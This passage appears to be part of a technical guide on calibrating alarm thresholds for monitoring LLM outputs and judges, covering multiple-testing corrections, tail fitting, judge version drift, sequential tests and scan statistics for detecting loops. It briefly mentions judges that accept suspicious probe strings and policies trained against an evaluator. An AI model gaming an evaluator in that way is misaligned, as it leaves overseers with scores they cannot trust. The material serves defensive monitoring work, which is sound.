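One condition is that the scores are independent. A thousand verdicts on the same colon and the same question, with the judge's randomness turned off, amount to one verdict. Weaker dependence has less effect. Majumdar and colleagues show that when scores are correlated only with near neighbours, the maximum still follows one of the three limits, because a long record then behaves like a smaller number of independent blocks. With Gaussian scores, mistaking 100 independent blocks for 1,000 would give an expected maximum of 3.24 instead of 2.51. There are very few exact results for strongly correlated scores.

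Another condition is that all the scores come from the same distribution. A probe set does not meet this condition, because someone chose its strings for being suspicious. Adding a string can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, but neither F(x)^n nor the Gumbel-tail fit can predict how the next string will affect it.

The distribution must also stay the same between the sample and the forecast. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the kind of queries or an adversary who adapts queries to the model. They suggest refitting the line during deployment as new queries arrive, which would shorten each forecast and capture gradual drift. A policy that trains against the evaluator is harder to forecast because each update shifts F towards whatever the evaluator accepts.

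## How is an alarm threshold for a maximum calibrated?

The most common mistake is to set a threshold on runs of one size and then use it on runs of another. Suppose a threshold gives 5% false alarms on runs of 100 independent outputs. A run of 1,000 outputs is equivalent to ten of those runs, and it stays below the threshold only if all ten do. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. For 10,000 outputs, the rate is above 99%.

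The four standard ways to correct for this differ in how much healthy data they need and what they assume about the scores.

### A stricter level for each output

The probability that at least one of n independent outputs exceeds the threshold is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to the intended false-alarm rate α and solving for p gives the *Šidák* correction:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

The *Bonferroni* correction, p = α/n, is simpler. For n = 1,000 and α = 5%, it gives 0.005%, compared with 0.00513% from the previous formula. Bonferroni doesn't require independence, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Since it is only slightly stricter here, it is the better default.

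The threshold rises with the number of outputs, and the size of the increase depends on the tail of the score distribution. Going from 100 outputs to 1,000 raises the threshold from 3.28 to 3.88 for standard Gaussian scores and from 7.6 to 9.9 for exponential ones.

It is hard to find a score that only one healthy output in 20,000 exceeds. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen point out in *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) that methods based on ranking N observed scores break down for error rates below 1/N. If the threshold is the highest of N healthy scores, the highest of n new healthy scores exceeds it with probability n/(N + n). Keeping that probability at 5% requires N = 19n, or 19,000 healthy outputs for a run of 1,000.

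With coarse scores, a suitable threshold may not exist, because the maximum of a healthy run may already be the top grade.

### Null runs of the same size

Another approach is to produce B healthy runs of the same size as the run under test and record the maximum of each. If b of them are at least as high as the new run's maximum, the p-value is

(b + 1)/(B + 1)

and the alarm fires when this is at most α. The reasoning is that if nothing is wrong, the new maximum is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1), so a 5% alarm needs at least 19 null runs.

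Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that using b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1) makes p-values too small. With 100 null runs and a target of 0.1%, an alarm based on b/B fires whenever b = 0, which happens in 1 of 101 healthy runs, about ten times the target rate. In a genetics study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero by chance, and no later correction could remove them. The added 1 counts the real data as one of the permutations. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the formal conditions for the formula.

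Nineteen null runs are enough in principle, but the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all possible sets of 19 runs. If a team generates one set and keeps using it, its actual rate depends on that set and has a 13.5% chance of being above 10%. With 199 null runs and the tenth-highest maximum as the threshold, that chance is below 1%.

This method works even when outputs within a run are dependent, because any duplicates and shared prompts will also occur in the null runs. But a healthy new run must be generated the same way as the null runs, with the same sampling settings, length limit and source of prompts. If all the null runs share one set of prompts and the new run uses a different set, the ranking argument fails.

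### Permuting whole rows

Sometimes the maximum is taken over tests instead of outputs. For example, a team may want to know whether a new version of a judge accepts any of ten probe strings more often than the old version did. The *Westfall–Young* method handles this in four steps:

1. For every problem, record both versions' verdicts on all ten strings.
2. For each string, calculate how much the acceptance rate rose, in units of its standard error, and note the largest of the ten rises.
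3. For each problem, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "old" and "new", using the same flip for all ten strings. Then recalculate the largest rise.
4. Repeat the third step 999 times and rank the real value among the results.

Permutation moves all ten verdicts on a problem together, so the permuted data keep the dependence between strings. If the judge always accepts all ten strings or none, the maximum behaves like a single test and the threshold comes out lower, whereas Bonferroni would still correct for ten tests. According to *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), no single-step method with one threshold for all tests has more power than this permutation method when there are very many tests, few real effects and dependence only within blocks. The method assumes that the labels are interchangeable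 when nothing has changed.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar permutation test to reward models. It measures a model's confidence in the better of two replies before and after a disturbance such as typos, then randomly flips the signs of the differences. It covers ten kinds of disturbance and corrects for multiple tests with a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure rather than by taking a maximum. This procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a diagnosis that lists several weaknesses. An alarm usually needs a limit on the chance of even one false finding.

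Permutation is much less useful for a maximum over outputs. Suppose we pool a suspect run with a healthy run of the same size and shuffle the outputs between them. The highest score lands in the suspect group in half of all shuffles, so the p-value is at least 50%, however extreme that score is.

### Fitting the tail

When healthy outputs are too scarce for any of this, the usual solution is *peaks-over-threshold*, which fits a curve to the upper tail and extends it. For a high enough starting value u, the amounts by which scores exceed u approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

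P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ is a scale, and γ is the same shape parameter that distinguishes the three limit laws for maxima. One can also cut the data into blocks and fit a limit law to the block maxima, but Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) rejected this in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* because the fit was sensitive to the number and size of the blocks.

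Solving for the threshold gives a formula that *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) uses to detect overloads in mobile networks:

t = u + (σ/γ) · ((qN/N_u)^(−γ) − 1)

where q is the target probability per output, N is the number of healthy scores and N_u is the number of them above u. When γ = 0, it becomes t = u + σ log(N_u/(qN)).

Suppose we have 2,000 healthy outputs and fit the top 2% (40 scores). We want false alarms on 5% of runs of 1,000 outputs, so q is 0.005% and N_u/(qN) is 400. With u and σ held fixed, the table shows the correct threshold for five values of γ and the false-alarm rate we would get by assuming γ = 0.

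| True γ | Correct threshold | False-alarm rate if we assume γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | u + 3.5σ | 0% |
| −0.1 | u + 4.5σ | 0.2% |
| 0 | u + 6.0σ | 5% |
| 0.1 | u + 8.2σ | 17% |
| 0.2 | u + 11.6σ | 32% |

With 40 scores, the standard error of γ is about 0.16 when the true value is near zero, so an error of 0.2 would not be unusual. The alarm fires far too often if the tail is heavier than assumed. If the tail is lighter, the threshold may be above any score a healthy output could get, and the detector will miss degenerate outputs that should have stood out.

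Published applications offer little evidence on extrapolating this far. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also fits the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 of them, but it targets the top 1%, which the data cover directly. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach false-alarm rates below 1/N, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%, which are both above 1/N.

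A threshold can also pass a check at one false-alarm level and fail at a stricter one. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026), a paper on a regression method for data streams, tested a Gaussian-type threshold for the maximum of a stream on 300 streams in which nothing changed. On the harder kind of data, the threshold gave false alarms on 12 streams (4.0%) at a nominal 5% level, and still on 10 (3.3%) at a nominal 1% level, because the true tail was heavier than Gaussian.

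Gruffaz and colleagues add that some distributions, such as the log-normal, approach the generalized Pareto form slowly, and that estimates of γ may be unstable in small samples when γ is negative. They assume that γ is not positive, partly because a heavy tail could push their threshold too high to be useful, but this concern is not evidence that the tail is light.

The appendix to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) recommends trying several values of u to see whether the answer is stable, carrying the uncertainty in the fit through to the threshold, and testing the final threshold once on healthy data that was not used to choose it. A standard goodness-of-fit test is too lenient when it is run on the same scores the curve was fitted to.

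### Outputs that are not independent

Outputs in a run often share prompts, and degenerate ones are often identical. The usual correction is to calculate how many independent observations the data are worth. If each group has m members and any two members of the same group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the nominal size divided by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Repeated verdicts on the same item add little independent information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge each item ten times. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, correlations between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that treated the verdicts as independent gave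 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate that did not contain the rate calculated from human labels in any of 42 combinations of judge, prompt and data.

Shared prompts have a milder effect. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 120 prompts with 20 answers each gave 2,400 answers, equivalent to 407 independent ones. Even a tiny correlation matters if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on a benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within subjects was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, and for one pair of models it was 31.5.

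These figures apply to averages. The corresponding quantity for a maximum is the *extremal index*, θ, a number between 0 and 1. As Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, explain, for high thresholds

P(M_n ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ)

so n dependent scores count as nθ independent ones. The inverse, 1/θ, is the average number of high scores that occur together. If every score is the largest of three consecutive random values, high scores come in threes and θ is 1/3.

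A design effect calculated for averages is a poor guide to the threshold for a maximum, because the two kinds of effective size can differ greatly. Suppose each score is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent noise. The average of 1,000 such scores is as reliable as the average of about 111 independent ones. But if the noise is Gaussian, θ is 1, and for high enough thresholds the maximum behaves as if all 1,000 scores were independent. If the noise is heavy-tailed (a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom), θ for the absolute scores is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 0.59.

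Ignoring this kind of dependence usually sets the alarm threshold too high. If 1,000 outputs are 100 distinct ones repeated ten times each, the Bonferroni threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% instead of 5%, and the test loses some power. Dependence in the healthy data used to fit a tail is a bigger danger, because it makes the fit look more precise than it is. *DANTE* (2026), a study of disturbances in the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, fitted a generalized Pareto tail to 36,941 similarity scores that reused the same stretches of data many times. The fit gave a standard error of 0.0044 for the shape parameter, but the effective sample size was about 608. If that figure applies to the fitted scores, the real standard error is nearly eight times larger. The study used a block bootstrap, which resamples whole stretches together, to estimate the uncertainty in its final threshold.

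### Null data that already contain degenerate outputs

All of these methods need healthy data, but healthy models sometimes produce degenerate outputs too. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines this problem for p-values that rank one new item against a reference set. Outliers in the reference set usually have high scores, so they make a new outlier look less unusual. The test then raises fewer false alarms than intended, but it also loses power. Contaminating items with low scores, such as the output "Thought process:" on a repetition measure, can have the opposite effect because they make ordinary scores look unusually high.

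A maximum is especially vulnerable to contamination because one degenerate output can determine its value for a null run. At the rate that Lyu and colleagues measured in an untrained model, roughly one in 9,000, about 10% of runs of 1,000 outputs would contain at least one degenerate output. The chance that at least one of 19 null runs is contaminated is then 87%. If a contaminated run contains a colon and colons get the highest anomaly score, a colon in the new run can only tie with it. The p-value is then at least 2/20, so an alarm set at the 5% level can't fire.

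More null runs will not solve this, since about 10% of them will contain a degenerate output too. If even one degenerate output matters, someone should read the top-scoring outputs in the null runs and remove only those they confirm to be degenerate, because automatically deleting high scorers lowers the threshold and causes false alarms. The alarm will then correctly fire on about 10% of ordinary runs, in addition to its false alarms. If a few degenerate outputs are acceptable and only an increase matters, a count is a better statistic than a maximum.

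### After an update

A threshold is only valid for the scorer and the stream of outputs used to set it. Because the threshold lies far into the tail, even a small shift in scores can change the false-alarm rate substantially. If scores are Gaussian and all of them rise by a third of a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate for runs of 1,000 outputs goes from 5% to about 17%.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a shift of about that size when they replaced Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 as a judge of research proposals. The newer version was more lenient by 0.33 standard deviations. The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was much worse. The new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

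Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways scores can change when a new judge replaces an old one, each needing a different response. If all scores move but keep their order, recalibration is enough. If the order changes, the new judge has to rescore the old outputs, because no formula can convert the old scores. If most scores collapse onto one value, the new judge shouldn't be used for that task. Zhang and Yang propose to tell these cases apart with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before the new judge scores anything important. They settled on the cut-offs after seeing some of their data, but the rule gave the right diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

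The cases can also change while the judge stays the same, for example because users behave differently. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as the resulting loss of agreement between the judge and human evaluation. Checking the judge's version number will not reveal this drift.

Some systems update the threshold continuously. The spacecraft detector refits its tail in every time window but limits changes in the threshold to 5% per window. This limit reduces the effect of any one unusual window, but a threshold that rises by 5% each time doubles in 15 windows, so a slow increase in degenerate outputs could still raise the threshold substantially.

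### Checking repeatedly

Teams often watch a run as it happens. Checking the maximum repeatedly doesn't raise the false-alarm rate if they fix the final number of outputs in advance and use the threshold for that number throughout. The running maximum never falls, so it crosses the threshold during the run if and only if the final maximum is above it.

The trouble starts when the run has no fixed end. A constant threshold will eventually produce a false alarm if healthy scores can exceed it at all. Recalculating a 5% threshold for the current size at every check also leads to more than 5% in total, because each check adds another opportunity. One solution is to divide the 5% over an unlimited future. For example, we could allow the kth block of 1,000 outputs a false-alarm rate of 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first block, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The sum over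 all blocks is 5%. The threshold rises as the run continues, so later faults have to be more extreme to be noticed. (Scanning a record with windows of several lengths adds still more opportunities, and it needs thresholds that depend on the length.)

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measures how often repeated checking causes false alarms when monitoring a judge. The judge regularly rescored a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors, and a standard test at the 5% level compared its recent scores with the labels after every new observation. On streams in which nothing changed, this test gave a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another.

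Li's alternative is based on betting. An account starts with 1 unit, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by 1 + λd, where d is how far the judge's score has moved from its baseline in one direction. The stake, λ, may depend only on past observations. If the judge has not changed, d averages zero and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the account then has at most a 1/c chance of *ever* reaching c units, however often anyone looks. Li ran ten such accounts on the first dataset, one for each direction of five grading criteria, and raised an alarm when the largest reached 100. By Bonferroni, the total false-alarm rate is at most 10%, and the measured rate was 3%.

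On the same data, this betting method detected a real, slightly more lenient judge version in 97% of streams, compared with 8% for Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector that Li calibrated on 60 null streams. With 50 anchors instead of 200, rescored a quarter as often, the betting method found the change in only 4 of 60 streams, so the result depends on having enough anchors. The method tests for a shift in average scores, so it can warn that a threshold is out of date, but it isn't a way to find single degenerate outputs.

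### The worst rate in an audit

Besides comparing the maximum with an alarm threshold, an audit usually reports it as a measurement, for example as the acceptance rate of the worst string, and this introduces a bias.

Suppose a judge accepts each of ten strings on exactly 2% of problems, and an auditor tries all ten on 200 problems. Each string should get about four acceptances, though some will get more or fewer by chance. If the verdicts are independent, the highest count averages 7.3, which is a rate of about 3.6%. Picking the highest of the ten rates introduces this upward bias, even though each rate is unbiased on its own. With 2,000 problems, the expected highest rate would be about 2.5%.

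The bias is large only when several strings have similar true rates and the sample is small. It is negligible for a string like the opening brace, which one Qwen judge accepted far more often than any other. It also hardly affects the 2.9% maximum that Zhao and colleagues reported for Master-RM-7B, because with 5,000 problems the standard error is about a quarter of a percentage point.

The same bias affects leaderboards, where it is known as the *winner's curse*. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it adds 0.9 percentage points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks and 173 entries. Across 14 benchmarks, the paper's estimates for the top score range from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

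The simplest fix is to take the string with the highest rate and measure it again on fresh problems. The new rate is unbiased for that string because luck in the first round doesn't affect the second. It may still be lower than the true maximum, since a different string could have the highest true rate.

Without fresh problems, one can estimate the bias from the existing ones. Xu and colleagues draw many random samples of tasks, find the winner in each, and average how far its score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set. The samples have to be smaller than the full set because ordinary resampling fails when entries are nearly tied. For 500 tasks they use samples of 268, then scale the estimated bias down to match the full set. To check the correction, they chose winners on one half of each benchmark and measured them on the other. It reduced the average error for first place from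 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population.

Another solution is to report *simultaneous intervals*, which are wide enough to cover all the true rates at once. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculates them for prompt-tuned models by repeatedly reweighting the benchmark items at random and recording the largest deviation among all the comparisons each time. Each item gets the same random weight in every comparison, which preserves the dependence between comparisons, much as Westfall–Young permutation does.

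For a small audit, a Bonferroni correction is enough, and only the lower limit needs it. Suppose that, of ten strings, the one with the highest observed rate is accepted on 7 of 200 problems, or 3.5%. A lower limit on the worst true rate has to allow for having picked the highest of ten, which reduces the 95% limit from about 1.6% for a string chosen in advance to about 1.0%. The ordinary 95% upper limit of about 6.5% is already valid for the worst true rate, because it is at least as high as the upper limit for the string that is truly worst, and that limit is correct 95% of the time.

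### When nothing is accepted

If an evaluator accepts none of n outputs, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. We can get a 95% upper limit by setting C to 95% in the formula for how many items to read and solving for p. When p is small, this gives

p ≈ 3/n

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This *rule of three* is common in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group, with n as the size of the subgroup.

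Here, each string is the equivalent of a subgroup. If a judge rejects each of ten strings on all 200 problems, the 2,000 clean verdicts give a limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the *average* rate, but the limit for any one string is 3/200, or 1.5%. Dependence between verdicts raises the limits further. If 2,400 verdicts are equivalent to only 407 independent ones, the limit is roughly 0.7% instead of 0.125%.

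*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same mathematics to compare how strongly a clean result counts against common and rare faults. The paper considers harmful replies, but the calculation applies to any yes-or-no outcome. After 520 prompts with no failures, the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, while the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. A clean audit of that size is therefore good evidence against a common fault but almost no evidence against a rare one.

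## How do scan statistics find a short degenerate stretch in a long record?

The maximum of single scores works well when one output or token is extreme by itself, but some faults produce only a cluster of slightly high scores. For example, a model may start repeating the same few sentences halfway through a long answer, though every word would be normal elsewhere. Or a server may fail for ten minutes during a run of 10,000 replies and return a burst of empty ones, too few to make the total for the run look odd. In both cases, nobody knows in advance where the cluster begins or how long it is.

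Loops are common on some kinds of task. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave models 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking mode on, looped on 4.7%. On AIME competition problems, the rates were 6.7% and zero. In the loops that Duan and colleagues examined closely, the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, dropped towards zero as soon as the loop began. The methods below are designed to detect this kind of sudden change.

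### The largest window sum

Let Y_1, ..., Y_n be the anomaly scores of a record in order, scaled so that healthy scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a window of w consecutive scores, add them up and divide by √w. If healthy scores are independent, this standardized sum also has a standard deviation of 1, whatever the width. The *scan statistic* is the largest standardized sum over all windows:

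Scan = max (Y_j + ... + Y_k)/√(k − j + 1), over all 1 ≤ j ≤ k ≤ n

If every score in a stretch of w tokens rises by μ standard deviations, the standardized sum over that stretch rises by μ√w. A rise of half a standard deviation is too small to detect in one token, but over 100 tokens it adds 5 to the standardized sum.

Joseph Naus began publishing on the problem in the 1960s, using windows of one fixed length. A typical question was whether the three months with the most cases in ten years of disease records had more cases than chance would explain. But the length of an outbreak is rarely known beforehand. In 1997 Martin Kulldorff published a version in which the window can vary in size and move across a map, and released SaTScan, which many health authorities now use to look for disease clusters. The null distribution of the maximum over all windows has no simple formula, so researchers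 usually scatter the same number of cases at random many times and calculate a p-value from the simulated maxima, as with the null runs in the previous section.

### Why short windows dominate

A record of 10,000 scores has about 50 million windows, but most overlap so heavily that there are far fewer separate chances of a high sum. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (Walther, 2022) gives a simple way to count these chances. About n/w windows of width w fit side by side in a record of n scores. For Gaussian scores, their sums are independent, and the highest is near √(2 log(n/w)). The other windows of that width are so strongly correlated with these that they barely raise the maximum. For n = 10,000, the typical highest sum is about 4.3 for single scores, 3.7 for windows of 10, 3.0 for windows of 100 and 2.1 for windows of 1,000.

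The overall maximum is near the largest of these values, √(2 log n), so the shortest windows determine the threshold. A window of width 100 has to reach at least 4.3 to trigger an alarm, although healthy windows of that width seldom get much above 3. The plain scan therefore detects short stretches well but loses power on long ones.

An obvious remedy is to give each width its own threshold:

√(2 log(n/w)) + κ

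The constant κ is the same for all widths, and we choose it by simulation so that the total false-alarm rate is the intended one. Dümbgen and Spokoiny introduced this correction in 2001. In very large samples, lowering the thresholds for long windows does not require much higher ones for short windows, because the highest sum for each width stays close to its typical value, and a threshold just above that value causes few extra alarms. Searching over places reduces the scan's power to detect a stretch, but searching over widths as well reduces it very little further. In the limit, the corrected scan detects everything that a scan using the right width could detect.

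### Why the first correction goes too far

At realistic sample sizes, the correction overcompensates. The highest of 10,000 independent Gaussian scores has a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the highest of ten. Only a few of the longest windows fit into a record side by side, so their highest sum is often well above its typical value. κ has to be large enough to allow for this, which also raises the threshold for short windows because κ applies to every width.

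Walther and Perry (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, measured how much the correction raises the threshold a single score must exceed. With 1,000 scores, the threshold is 4.14 under the plain scan and 5.09 under the corrected one. The plain scan would need a threshold that high only for a record between ten and a hundred times as long. The optimality theory is too coarse to reflect this difference. Walther and Perry prove that if the plain scan reliably detects very short stretches as the number of scores grows without limit, it would still do so with a constant as large as 100 added to its threshold.

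They recommend three other calibrations, all of which accept slightly worse detection of the very longest stretches. One is a variant of a penalty by Sharpnack and Arias-Castro, with the threshold

√(2 log[(en/w)(1 + log w)²]) + κ

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The factor (1 + log w)² grows with the width and cancels much of the reduction for long windows. For n = 10,000, the threshold for windows of 100 is only 0.26 below that for single scores, whereas the first correction lowers it by 1.26.

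The *blocked scan* groups windows of similar width into blocks, with the widest window in each block about twice as long as the narrowest. It sets a false-alarm rate for each block and uses simulation to find the threshold that produces that rate. Blocks are numbered from the shortest windows to the longest, and the Bth block's rate is proportional to 1/B, so the shortest windows get the largest share of false alarms. The method does not require the scores to be Gaussian.

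The *Bonferroni scan* uses the same blocks but needs no simulation if the distribution of a single window sum is known. A Bonferroni correction for all 50 million windows would be far too strict, so this scan examines only a sparse grid of them. The grid is coarse enough to keep the correction small, but some window on it always overlaps most of any stretch that matters. With 10,000 scores, windows of 64 to 127 scores may begin and end only at multiples of 19, which leaves 1,566 windows out of about 634,000. These windows form the fourth of eight blocks. At a total false-alarm rate of 10%, this block's share is 0.92%, or about 6 in a million per window, and its threshold is 4.38. The threshold for the block of windows shorter than 16 is 4.93.

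### A hundred tokens in ten thousand

Suppose a record contains 10,000 independent Gaussian token scores with standard deviation 1, and a degenerate stretch raises 100 neighbouring scores by μ. A single score has to rise by about 4.3 to match the highest healthy one. The sum over the window containing exactly those 100 scores rises by 10μ standard deviations, so a plain scan with a threshold of 4.3 needs μ = 0.43. A scan with size-dependent thresholds uses 3.0 for this window and needs μ = 0.30. The overall mean rises by μ/100, which is μ of its standard deviations, so a test based on the mean needs μ to be well over 1.

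These thresholds are rough because they set the signal equal to the highest noise, which gives only about even odds of an alarm, and because they leave out κ. The figure of 4.3 assumes only one raised token. When a hundred tokens are raised, the highest exceeds μ by about 2.5 by chance, so the single-token maximum needs a μ of only about 2.

Walther and Perry's simulations allow a more exact comparison. The table gives the μ at which each method fires 80% of the time, with false alarms on 10% of healthy records. The scan values follow from the simulation results for n = 10,000, and the values for the single-token maximum and the overall mean follow from the Gaussian distribution.

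| Length of stretch | Single-token maximum | Overall mean | Plain scan | First correction | Sharpnack–Arias-Castro | Bonferroni scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 212 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 21 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

For a stretch of 100 tokens, summing scores within windows makes a fourfold difference. Size-dependent thresholds lower the required μ from 0.53 to between 0.47 and 0.50, a much smaller drop than the one from 0.43 to 0.30 calculated with the rough formulas. With a million scores and a stretch of 1,000, the Sharpnack–Arias-Castro version still improves on the plain scan by only about 9%. A team that already runs a plain scan would lose little by keeping it, unless it expects faults that cover at least a tenth of the record.

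### A burst of empty replies

For yes-or-no scores, such as whether a reply is empty, Kulldorff's version compares the rate a inside a window with the rate b outside it and the rate c in the whole record. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

w[a log(a/c) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − c))] + (n − w)[b log(b/c) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − c))]

Walther and Perry recommend scanning with the square root of twice this quantity, because the square root behaves much like a Gaussian score. They also recommend counting only windows where a is above b.

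Suppose 50 of 10,000 replies are empty, which is normal for the system, but 8 of the 50 fall within 100 consecutive replies, where we would expect 0.5. The maximum single score is 1, as in every run of this system, so neither it nor the total reveals the cluster. The formula gives 15.6, and the square root of twice that is 5.6. If the window had been chosen in advance, the probability of 8 or more empty replies would be about 1 in 20 million, the same as the probability that a Gaussian score exceeds 5.3. So 5.6 is a reasonable summary. The ordinary standardized sum, (8 − 0.5)/0.705, is 10.6 and would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

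A permutation test can supply the threshold for a scan statistic. Shuffling the outputs in a record breaks up clusters, which changes the scan statistic but not the maximum over single outputs. The test assumes that order carries no information in a healthy run. If the prompts arrive sorted by topic, a stretch of unusual prompts can look just like a server fault.

### Rolling means in language-model detectors

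Several detectors for language models are scan statistics under other names. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. A probe gives each token a score, and the scores have to be combined into one for the whole text. One of their methods, the *max of rolling means*, averages the scores over every window of T consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

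max over i of (s_i + s_(i+1) + ... + s_(i+T−1))/T

The scan used a fixed window of T = 40 scores, which makes it Naus's fixed-window scan. It divides each window's sum by T instead of √T, but the same window has the highest value either way because T is the same for every window. The choice of divisor matters if the window width w varies. Dividing by w gives the window's average, which can never exceed its highest score, so the largest average over all widths is just the highest single score. A scan with variable windows therefore has to divide by √w.

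A fixed window works best when its width matches the length of the degenerate stretch. By the same rough estimate as above, a stretch of 100 tokens in 10,000 needs μ = 0.30 to be detected with a window of 100, but 0.53 with a window of 40 and 0.51 with a window of 400. The formula gives no score for a reply shorter than the window, such as one that is just a colon.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies degenerate outputs, which McKenzie and colleagues did not test. De Negri and colleagues had each of three open models answer 3,630 prompts ten times, with up to 4,096 tokens per answer. On the main test prompts, 3.2% to 8.6% of answers ended in a loop. One of their detectors averages the model's entropy over the most recent tokens and flags a token when the average is unusually low. They set its threshold using the lowest average in each healthy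 answer, so that at most 1% of healthy answers raised an alarm. This is in effect a fixed-window scan calibrated on null runs, where each healthy answer is one run.

The share of looping text flagged depended heavily on the width of the window. On the model Apertus, windows of 8 tokens flagged none of it, windows of 64 flagged 2%, 128 flagged 23% and 256 flagged 67%. At 2,048 tokens the share fell to 37%. Healthy answers often contain short runs of tokens that the model is almost certain of, so averages over short windows reach the top of the scale in healthy text too. Very long windows probably react late because they still contain so much text from before the loop. On Llama-3.1-8B, no width flagged more than 4% of the looping text, so entropy was the wrong score to scan for that model.

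These loops were also long. On Apertus, the median loop began around token 820 and ran to the limit, filling about 80% of the answer. De Negri and colleagues counted an answer as healthy if it looped for a while and then ended normally. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about brief loops inside long outputs, where a scan should have its greatest advantage.

*LoopGuard* (2026) applies fixed limits to a sliding window of 256 tokens. One warning sign is that fewer than 20% of the tokens in the window are distinct. The method also requires the repetition to persist for several steps, which should prevent some false alarms from brief, legitimate repetition, such as in a table.

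Detectors that run while a model is writing often use a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, a close relative of the scan:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + Y_t − k)

The CUSUM statistic C_t grows while scores stay above k and returns to zero when they have been low for long enough. It equals the largest total of Y − k over all windows that end at t, or zero if every such total is negative, so it covers every possible starting point without storing any windows. The CUSUM subtracts a fixed k from each score, whereas the scan divides by √w, so the user has to choose how large a rise to look for but not how long. Duan and colleagues applied a CUSUM to a model's internal states to predict loops before any text repeats. According to De Negri and colleagues, it caught 64% to 76% of loops in time, with false-alarm rates of 24% to 34%, which would be too high for most alarms.

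### Correlated scores

The thresholds above assume independent scores, but neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores. Enikeeva, Munk and colleagues (2019), in *Bump detection in the presence of dependency*, worked out the cost for Gaussian scores. If the correlation between neighbours is ρ and fades geometrically with distance, the smallest detectable rise is larger by a factor of

√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

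For ρ = 0.7 this is 2.38, so the 0.30 in the example becomes 0.72. Negative correlation makes detection easier but is less likely in text.

A scan that ignores the correlation also gives false alarms constantly. With ρ = 0.7, the standardized sum of 100 healthy scores has a standard deviation of about 2.35 instead of 1. The plain scan's 10% threshold for 10,000 scores is 4.71, which is then only two standard deviations above the mean. About 2% of healthy 100-score windows exceed it, and more than 99% of healthy records contain at least one that does. This kind of dependence barely affects the maximum of single Gaussian scores, as we saw in the previous section. It affects a scan because the scan averages scores before taking the maximum, and the design effect applies to those averages.

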